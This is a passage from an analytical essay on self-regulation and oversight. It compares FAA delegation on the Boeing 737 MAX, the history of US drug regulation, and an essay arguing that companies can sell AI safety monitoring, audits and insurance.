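On 30 March 2016 the MAX programme's leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Three FAA offices had very different information:

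| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | Its knowledge of the stronger MCAS before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decide what training pilots need | None, though it agreed to the change in the manual |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervise the work delegated to Boeing | None, because Boeing did not notify it or update the plans |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Test how the aircraft handles | Its test pilots knew, but did not tell the other two |

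Boeing did not hide the change from the whole agency. In February 2021, one of a series of post-crash reviews by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that weaknesses in the FAA's own guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The same report said the FAA lacked "a complete understanding" of Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, according to World of Aviation.

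Delegation probably contributed to this. An engineer who has worked through a safety analysis can see that a larger stabiliser movement undermines its assumption about pilots. One who has only received Boeing's description of the system may not know which assumption to question.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury acquitted the more senior pilot in 2022.

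### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the vane gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what to do, and the crew used switches to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches.

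The following morning a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure but let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018 its risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 soon after it left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

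The shared cause of the two crashes was a design that allowed one false reading to start a dangerous sequence and left the pilots to work out what was happening. Some people blamed the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that its mechanic had supplied as proof of the repair. A better entry in the maintenance log might well have saved Flight 610. But both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and the two airlines had quite different reputations for training.

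### Pressure inside Boeing and the FAA

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the engineers it had authorised to act for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee obtained the results from a whistleblower. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the Committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

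The survey does not show how often pressure changed an engineer's decision, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the FAA had already found a related problem. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations with Boeing for $12 million, after finding that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing. The settlement barred the two heads of Boeing's unit from advocating for the company.

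The government's own engineers also complained of pressure. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across all the staff surveyed, only a quarter replied.

A dispute over another Boeing aircraft, the 787, shows what they meant. Boeing had lined part of the 787's wings with copper foil to keep lightning from igniting the fuel inside. It decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change because of the fire risk, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. The FAA's head of safety saw nothing wrong with building the wings before approval, since Boeing bore the financial risk if the agency refused. One FAA official thought Boeing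 had counted on the cost of scrapping the wings to win approval.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all of this work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a View from the Wing blog post that defends delegation, gives figures of roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The manufacturer's staff have spent years on a particular wing or computer, and a government inspector who took over their checks would still depend on them for much of the information.

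Accidents also fell over a long period under delegation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the company-run units were in full operation. It is therefore hard to argue that delegation usually produces dangerous aircraft. But many other things made flying safer over those years, and the figure leaves out foreign airlines, which operated both aircraft that crashed.

The FAA's staff shortage is a better argument for delegating routine work than for delegating everything. The agency could examine a system that can move the controls by itself without 40,000 engineers, as long as it had enough experienced people to recognise such a system and question the company's analysis of it.

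### The 2020 law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, and its main provisions correspond closely to what went wrong on the MAX:

| Safeguard | How it failed on the MAX | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the approving engineer | Boeing chose and managed the engineers, and many felt pressure | The FAA approves each new member of a company's unit, and managers face penalties for interfering |
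| Disclosure of hazards and changes | Boeing did not report the slow simulator response or tell every relevant office about the stronger MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that act without a pilot's command |
| The regulator's understanding | The FAA delegated documents on MCAS without grasping what they assumed | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of critical features |

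The duty to disclose is probably the most useful of these changes, because an engineer no longer has to decide whether a worry that no rule covers is serious enough to report. But the duty works only if someone at the FAA can tell which disclosures matter.

Independence has been harder to secure. Earlier that December, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general found that Boeing's system did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing then reorganised its unit. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law called the reorganisation an improvement,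 but warned that managers could still retaliate against the engineers through pay and layoff rankings.

Congress also relaxed one of the law's requirements, that new types of airliner approved after December 2022 have a modern system to help pilots deal with several warnings at once. The MAX lacks one because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and too expensive. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by the deadline, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

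### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had opened the panel in the factory to allow a repair, closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and made no record of the job. Unlike MCAS, which was a design fault, this was a production mistake.

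An FAA employee, not Boeing, signed the airworthiness certificate for the aircraft with the missing bolts. The FAA had taken over final certificates for all new MAX aircraft in November 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. By the time that aircraft was complete, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been, so a final check by an independent inspector could hardly have caught the mistake, though somebody watching the repair might have.

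The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. The accident also ended an attempt by FAA officials to give Boeing its authority back. According to View from the Wing, the attempt began in August 2023, and the inspector general criticised the officials for having no objective criteria. Problems found in 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the case for the 787 was based on three inspections.

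In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. The agency had seen improvement in most of the areas it reviewed, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. The ODA covers much more than final certificates. From 29 September the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue these certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks.

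On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue the certificates for every new MAX and 787, starting on 20 July. It explained that production quality had looked similar over eight months whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Werner (2026) reports in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* that the agency had also allowed MAX production to rise to 47 a month.

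Alternating weeks gave the FAA a much better comparison than it had in 2023, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the agency was comparing their results with its own, so they may have been unusually careful. The FAA's stronger argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time watching assembly, where the Alaska Airlines bolts went missing. That benefit depends on the agency keeping its inspectors in the factory.

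The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, so it doesn't show whether Boeing's engineers are now freer to object to a design. Boeing still cannot approve the MAX 7 or the MAX 10 by itself. Ostrower reports in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that Boeing and the FAA have held their last meeting before a decision on the MAX 10.

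## Drug companies' own tests and the state's power to refuse

American drug companies test their own products, as Boeing does, but their employees can't approve a medicine on the government's behalf. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress built up the state's power over medicines between 1902 and 1962, usually after a product had killed people.

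### How a company proves its case

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results with a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to stop them. Early trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses they can tolerate. Later trials compare the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill) in hundreds or thousands of patients. The researchers usually assign patients to the two groups at random and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is in which group.

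The company designs these trials, pays for them and either runs them or hires another firm to do so. The FDA can object to the design, and its statisticians receive the records of individual patients, so they can repeat the company's calculations. Its inspectors can also compare those records with the originals at the hospitals. If the evidence is too weak, the company has to run more trials or give up. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* explains that manufacturers have had to prove since 1938 that a drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works.

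The FDA is less financially independent than it was when Congress gave it these powers. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their drugs, and fees now cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on human medicines. A company pays whether its drug passes or fails, so the FDA doesn't lose the fee by refusing one. But every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the agency negotiates review deadlines with the industry, which gives companies some influence over how the agency works.

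### Antitoxin, advertisements and an elixir

In 1901 the health department of St Louis made diphtheria antitoxin from the blood of a horse that had caught tetanus. Officials released some of the contaminated serum, and 13 children died. Nine children in New Jersey died soon afterwards from contaminated smallpox vaccine. Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which required companies that sold vaccines, serums and antitoxins across state lines to get a licence every year, according to USP's *1902 Biologics Control Act*. A federal laboratory enforced the law.

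Established manufacturers supported the law, as aviation companies would support regulation of their own industry in 1926. The St Louis deaths had damaged trust in every maker's antitoxin, even though the city itself had made the bad batch. Large companies could also meet the new standards more easily than small ones.

Ordinary drugs needed no licence. A 1906 law punished false labels but did not make companies test anything. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body, had started its own scheme, the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. According to Fishbein's *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, the council began mainly as a way to advise the editor of the AMA's journal on which drug advertisements to accept. A company that kept its ingredients secret or couldn't support its claims lost its best route to doctors.

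In 1905, only a handful of about 250 medical journals refused advertisements for patent medicines and the income they brought, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The AMA later became less independent. After 1924, drug advertising paid for a growing share of its expenses, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. In the terms used for boiler insurers and testing laboratories, the AMA gradually changed from an outsider to an insider. It stopped awarding its seal of acceptance in 1955.

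The council could not stop a company from selling a drug without its approval. In June 1937 a salesman at the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. According to the FDA, the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died after taking it.

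The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the government would have had no case. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), politicians had already settled most of their arguments over a new drug law, but the bill was stalled in Congress until the deaths.

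The 1938 Act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. It did not specify the tests, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

### Thalidomide

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician it had just hired. She thought the clinical evidence was thin and wanted data on long-term toxicity. Merrell put heavy pressure on her and her superiors, but she kept refusing, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. In the autumn of 1961 health officials abroad linked the drug to babies born with severely shortened limbs. Thousands of such babies were eventually born worldwide.

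The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but that law barely controlled experimental use. Merrell had given the drug to nearly 20,000 Americans without the agency's knowledge, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States.

The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, argues that the agency might well have approved thalidomide in the end. It quotes two drug researchers who believe the drug would have passed even under the stricter rules of 1962, because the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. They may be right. Kelsey did not predict the birth defects, but by insisting on better evidence she delayed the drug until the harm became visible in other countries.

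The scandal revived a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun out of concern about high drug prices and doubtful claims, the subjects of hearings he opened in 1959. Congress dropped his price controls but passed much of the rest on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well controlled" studies by qualified experts, and had to report side effects promptly. The FDA gained closer control of human trials, most of which now required the patient's consent. A drug also needed the agency's explicit approval, whereas before it could be approved by default if officials ran out of time.

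### A test of 24 years of company claims

The 1962 Act also covered drugs that companies had introduced since 1938 with evidence only of safety. About 4,000 were still on sale, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether they worked. The review is the best measure of how well companies' own standards had ensured that drugs were effective, because it covered nearly the whole market rather than a few notorious products.

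Thirty panels of six experts reviewed the drugs between 1966 and 1969. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, they judged each claim separately. They could use published research, the FDA's files, evidence from the manufacturer and their own clinical experience. The panels covered about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They rated 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything the maker claimed, and rated 40 per cent of the uses less than "effective".

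The FDA then made the final decisions, after companies had submitted more evidence and in some cases run new trials. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, so about a third of the products it had decided on failed. The makers of those that failed had more than twenty years after the Act to produce a convincing study.

*Cardiovascular Drugs* (Freis, 1970) describes two of the panels' review of some 300 heart and blood-pressure products. Many claims rested on "flimsy evidence", often a few doctors' testimonials. More than 50 products contained crude or partly purified extracts of one plant, although the pure active ingredients were available. Some manufacturers had added vitamins. Others recommended doses too low to reduce many patients' blood pressure, apparently because low doses caused fewer side effects and so pleased more customers.

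Testimonials were a poor guide because many patients improve whatever they take. In one trial of drugs for angina (chest pain caused by heart disease), half of the patients on a placebo reported fewer attacks for the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting pills did better than the placebo. The panels did find good evidence for digitalis, a long-established heart drug, and for many blood-pressure drugs and diuretics, so companies could run proper studies when they had reason to.

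A drug could be counted as a failure because nobody had studied it well, since the legal test was whether its maker had substantial evidence that it worked. Some historians of psychiatry argue that the review removed useful psychiatric drugs for this reason. But if a company had sold a drug for decades without learning whether it worked, its own standards were still inadequate.

Removing a drug from sale was also much harder than refusing to approve it. Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, was one of Upjohn's most popular products. When the FDA moved to withdraw it after the review, Upjohn sued, according to Mintz (1969). The agency won in an appeals court in 1970, but other cases took far longer. The most recent final decision, on tablets combining oestrogens and androgens, came on 27 May 2026, and five proceedings were still open, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation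 (DESI)*. The drugs involved can stay on the market until those proceedings end.

### The medicines that did not arrive

The best-known case against the 1962 law is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

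The number of new drugs a year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, so Peltzman had to estimate what would have happened without it. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a formula that predicted each year's new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 a year, to the law. As a check, he noted that America had introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971.

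The law could still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would stop using a useless drug after trying it, but drugs introduced in 1960–62 had kept their market share four years after launch. He concluded that the law had prevented little waste and had cost patients $330 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits, comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

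The benefit side of this calculation is open to doubt. The angina trial shows that patients and doctors can be satisfied with a pill that does nothing, so steady sales do not prove that a drug works. Peltzman found that drugs AMA experts doubted lost about 13 per cent of their market share each year, so doctors were learning something. But the efficacy review still found ineffective products that had sold for decades.

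His main estimates also left out most new products. Before 1962, new chemical entities were only about 12 per cent of new products. Most of the rest were combinations of existing drugs, which the panels were particularly critical of. Peltzman assumed that the products he left out brought no net benefit, and he considered this cautious because their sales had held up too. He covered the law's effects on safety in a separate book, not in this article.

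The argument that regulation reduced the number of new drugs is stronger, though the estimate of 25 lost drugs a year is probably too high. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious in many countries, and research was becoming less productive in Britain as well. Later economists who compared Britain and the United States still blamed regulation for part of the American decline. Approval was also slow. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, followed 132 applications from 1975 and found that the 69 approved by May 1979 had taken about 20 months on average. Only one met the six-month legal limit.

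Policymakers gave Peltzman and similar critics an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an early essay on the Cato Institute's website, but concern about delay eventually led to the fees of 1992. A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. This is an argument for quicker decisions, but companies still had to test those vaccines in large randomised trials first.

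The efficacy rule also improved companies' ability to test their drugs. According to the FDA, many set up rigorous research programmes with controlled trials for the first time after 1962. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the weak evidence in the heart-drug files makes the claim easy to believe.

### Sealed bottles

Drug companies have also adopted safety measures quickly. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide and put back on shop shelves. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million. That November it brought the product back in a glued box, with a plastic band around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle.

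On 5 November, about five weeks after the first deaths from poisoned Tylenol, the FDA published a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines. The industry's trade association had asked for a national rule, partly because local governments were starting to write their own. Tylenol lost most of its market share after the poisonings and regained most of it within about a year.

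The circumstances were unusually favourable. Seals already existed and cost a few cents, buyers could see them, and a poisoner could just as easily have chosen a competitor's capsules. Johnson & Johnson was also a victim of the crime, so it could act without admitting that its product was defective. Tampering is too rare for anyone to measure how many deaths the seals have prevented, but they did not stop every poisoner. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and within days the company stopped selling non-prescription capsules and switched to solid tablets. That June two people near Seattle died from poisoned capsules of Excedrin, a competing painkiller.

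### Companies and regulators writing standards together

By the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in America, Europe and Japan often had to repeat tests because each government had its own requirements. In 1990 regulators and drug-industry associations from all three places founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Company and government scientists draft its guidelines together, but only the regulators can adopt the final text. Each government then puts it into effect under its own law.

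One guideline deals with how many people should take a drug before approval if patients will use it for years and their condition doesn't threaten their lives. It suggests about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. These numbers set a limit on what a company can discover. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance of seeing no case among *n* people is:

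(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A trial of 1,500 people has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a side effect that strikes one person in 500, and an 86 per cent chance of missing one that strikes one in 10,000. A side effect that appears only after a year of use is harder still to find, because so few people have taken the drug that long. Some dangers will therefore appear only after the drug is on sale, even if everyone has been honest.

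Companies had a strong financial reason to take part, since one set of tests costs less than three. Boiler makers favoured a single code for the same reason. The wish to save money can also lead to less testing. The council cut the recommended length of the longest routine toxicity studies in rats from twelve months to six, which saved money and animals. Its experts judged that the extra months revealed little, while critics thought they could reveal damage that develops slowly. Regulators have the final vote, so companies cannot settle such questions among themselves.

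### Industry codes on advertising

Britain and Sweden leave much of the control of drug advertising to the industry. National regulators remain responsible for the law, but they rely on bodies that the companies' trade associations set up and fund. Anyone can complain to these bodies, and a company that loses a case pays a charge. Industry representatives hold half of the seats on each country's appeal board, with doctors and members of the public among the rest.

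Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, examined every published ruling from 2004 to 2012. Both countries averaged more than one breach a week:

| 2004–12 | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Serious cases | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the industry body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
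| Complaints from the national drug regulator | 7 | 99 |
| Average charges a year, 2009–12 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Most of the violations were misleading claims. Others included promoting a drug before it had a licence and advertising prescription drugs to the public. Across the two countries, 46 companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven committed more than ten each.

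A high count of breaches can mean that a scheme is catching offenders, and the Swedish body did look for them. The British body was also supposed to monitor advertising, but it opened only two cases that way in nine years and otherwise waited for complaints. More than 60 per cent of the complaints came from health professionals and other individuals, including current and former employees of drug companies. Breaches fell in both countries over the period, but in Sweden they fell by 23 per cent while the amount of material companies submitted for checking fell by 41 per cent, so the advertising itself may not have become more honest.

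The charges were too small to deter a large company. They came to about €51 per €1 million of sales in Britain and €140 in Sweden. The British body had stronger penalties, including audits and public reprimands, and three rulings led to temporary suspension from the trade association. But a misleading claim can earn a company far more than €10,600, roughly the average cost of a British case. Zetterqvist and colleagues recommend larger fines, more monitoring and checks on advertisements before publication.

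### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, in May 1999. It worked about as well as older drugs and was meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers. To prove this, Merck paid for a trial in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, but more of the patients taking it had heart attacks.

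The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks during the trial, but after the cut-off date Merck had set for counting heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. All three were in a group at lower risk of heart disease, so leaving them out made it easier to suggest that the danger was confined to people who already had heart trouble. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but the trial could not show whether that was right because it had no placebo group.

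The FDA had the full figures before the article appeared and made them public at a hearing in February 2001. The label did not carry a warning about heart attacks until April 2002, because the FDA could not simply order one and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The power to refuse a drug gave the agency great leverage before approval but much less afterwards.

Merck was also testing Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. Company documents from later lawsuits show that in April 2001 its staff combined two of these trials and counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among a similar number on a placebo. In the report it sent the FDA that July, Merck mostly counted deaths that occurred while patients were taking the drug or placebo, or shortly afterwards, and reported 29 deaths for Vioxx and 17 for the placebo. Both ways of counting are legitimate,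 but the second made the difference look much smaller. Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly.

A third trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, finally compared the drug with a placebo for long enough to show the harm. Of about 1,300 patients on Vioxx, 46 had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

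Merck, like the sellers of leaded petrol and PFAS, held most of the evidence about its own product. But the law made Merck run controlled trials and give the results to a regulator, which is why the danger came out in a little over five years rather than after several decades. Doctors still saw a less complete account than the FDA did, and the FDA depended on Merck's choice of analysis.

Medical journals had already begun to deal with part of this problem. Three weeks before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a group of leading editors announced that they would publish a trial only if the company had entered it in a public register before the first patient joined. They did so largely because another company had kept quiet about unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. Companies had a strong reason to comply, since they need articles in good journals to persuade doctors. Between May and October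 2005, the number of trials in the main American register rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and to post the results of many of them. The same law let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or to change its main measure of success afterwards. Registration alone would not have revealed the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, because outsiders still don't usually get individual patients' records.

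Compliance has been patchy. Researchers at Oxford checked about 4,200 trials whose results were due in 2018 and 2019 and found that 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not yet fined any.

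## Companies that sell AI safety products, audits and insurance

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new medicine in the United States, but no American agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it. Companies that want to sell AI safety therefore have to find customers willing to pay for it. Some sell software that monitors AI systems, and others test the systems, certify them or insure users against the systems' mistakes. Most of their customers are businesses that use AI or build products on it, rather than the few frontier developers that train the most capable models.

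### The argument for safety start-ups

In their BlueDot essay, Mawby and Landes's first argument for such companies is that a company that handles real traffic learns of new ways to misuse AI sooner than a researcher who doesn't. People find these methods in products already in use, and nobody announces them. The histories of chemicals and aircraft support this argument, although the example of Boeing's engineers also shows that insiders can see a hazard and fail to report it.

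Mawby and Landes also treat revenue as a test of usefulness, because a company finds out quickly if nobody wants its product, while a research group can survive for years by persuading grant-makers that its work matters. But a sale shows only that a customer wanted the product. After 1962, the FDA found that about a third of the older drug products it ruled on were ineffective, and some of those had sold well for decades.

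Products also spread more easily than papers, because an executive who knows nothing about AI research can still approve a budget for monitoring software. Mawby and Landes compare AI to card payments. The shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank each have a chance to stop a fraud, so it would be foolish to leave the whole job to the banks. A request to an AI application likewise passes through filters, routing software and monitoring tools as well as the model. This is a good argument about misuse of ordinary applications, but a weaker one about dangers that arise inside a frontier developer, before any outside vendor's software is involved.

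They expect investors to pay for much of this. They cite an estimate that venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that develops AI, raised $180 million in one round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers spend in a year. But it isn't a safety vendor, so its fundraising doesn't show that investors want to pay for safety.

Finally, they argue that once companies can buy safety, governments can require it. Congress required air brakes, and the FAA required ground-proximity warnings. But governments don't always require a safety product once it is on the market. Saws with SawStop's brake had been on sale for years when the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped its proposed rule on table saws.

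Mawby and Landes expect many start-ups with a strong safety purpose to drift into making AI more capable, or into other markets that grow faster. They also concede that companies will keep some research secret and that some necessary work will never attract a paying customer. But they argue that academics and non-profits have bad incentives too, such as pleasing grant-makers, and that a company's bankruptcy at least makes its failure visible. They also write that "mission drift is often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a poor one. That is true when nobody needs the product, but customers may also refuse to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people, and then the market pushes a company away from a good mission.

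### Seven precedents

The essay supports its case with seven examples of companies that "ship safety" without waiting for permission. An example is more useful as a precedent if the company reduced a hazard from its own industry, gave something up to do so, and its rivals followed.

| Precedent | Was the hazard from its own industry? | Cost to the company | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's seat belt, 1959 | Yes | Licence fees it could have charged | Mostly once laws required belts |
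| Toyota's hybrid patents, 2019 | Yes, exhaust emissions | Possible licence fees, partly offset by selling technical help | Many already made their own hybrids |
| Meta's Llama 3 model, 2024 | Unclear, since Meta released a model and not a protection | Small, because Meta did not live by selling access to models | Others released models too, some of them earlier |
| Levi Strauss's supplier audits, 1991 | Yes, conditions in clothing factories | Inspections, and some suppliers dropped | Yes, such codes became common |
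| Cloudflare's Project Galileo, 2014 | Mostly no, the attackers were outsiders | Free service for small websites | Google had started a similar service in 2013 |
| WhatsApp's encryption, 2016 | Partly, since a messaging company can otherwise read messages | Access to what users wrote | Some did, and Apple had encrypted its own messages earlier |
| Apple's storage of fingerprints, 2013 | Yes, its own fingerprint reader | Some engineering | Yes, partly through Google's rules for Android phones |

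Levi Strauss is the most relevant example for an AI vendor, because it used its buying power to impose standards on other companies. Nike, Gap and many others adopted similar codes within a few years. But auditors could still miss dangers such as locked exits. In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at a clothing factory in Karachi, weeks after the factory was certified for good working conditions.

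WhatsApp is a strong example of an insider distributing safety technology that outsiders developed. Open Whisper Systems, a small group funded largely by grants and donations, had designed the encryption, and WhatsApp gave it to about a billion people. Police forces argue that the same encryption hides child abuse, so people disagree about how much safer it made users overall.

The essay overstates what Apple did by claiming that it keeps face and fingerprint data in a separate chip, where nobody can steal it or legally demand it. Apple uses an isolated part of the phone's main processor, which makes theft very hard but not impossible. Some American courts have also let police make a suspect unlock a phone with a finger. Apple's best-known clash with the US government, in 2016, was over an iPhone that had no fingerprint reader.

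Llama 3 is the weakest precedent. Outside researchers can study a model more thoroughly if they can download it, but downloading it also lets people strip out its safeguards. Several capable models were also already available to download when Meta released Llama 3, including earlier ones from Meta and the French company Mistral.

None of the seven companies had to delay its main product or sell less of it, so the examples can't show what an AI developer would do if safety required it to hold back a profitable model. Mawby and Landes also write that all seven needed a large company's resources and market position, which is a weak basis for advising readers to found small companies. Westinghouse, Hartford Steam Boiler and SawStop would have been closer precedents, since each started small and sold safety to other companies. Their records are mixed. Railways took decades to fit air brakes to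 all their freight cars, and the established toolmakers turned SawStop down.

### Two objections and an investor's case

One of the two main objections from readers of the essay was that safety companies have a bad record of sticking to safety and usually end up making things worse. Mawby and Landes replied that there were too few examples to call this a pattern. They named Anthropic as the strongest example for the objection, because it was founded on safety and now clearly speeds up AI development, but pointed out that it had used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They also cited an estimate that the world spends 250 times as much on AI capabilities as on safety, and argued that ruling out a whole type of organisation would be too cautious.

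Critics often add OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019. These two prominent cases are a serious warning to anyone who plans to make AI safer by building it. They are weaker evidence about monitoring firms and auditors, which don't need to train frontier models to make money. A vendor can still fail by telling its paying customers what they want to hear.

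The other objection was that AI's visible mistakes slow its spread, so a company that fixes them may speed up deployment while deeper dangers remain. The reply was that developers race for money and national security, not because safety research reassures them. Fewer mistakes might make it harder to win public support for a pause, but probably only slightly.

That reply leaves out the companies that use AI, and vendors openly promise them faster adoption. A certificate or monitoring tool that halves the risk from each AI system but leads businesses to use three times as many would increase total harm by half. It would reduce harm only if use less than doubled. Nobody yet has the figures to say whether these products are increasing or reducing total harm.

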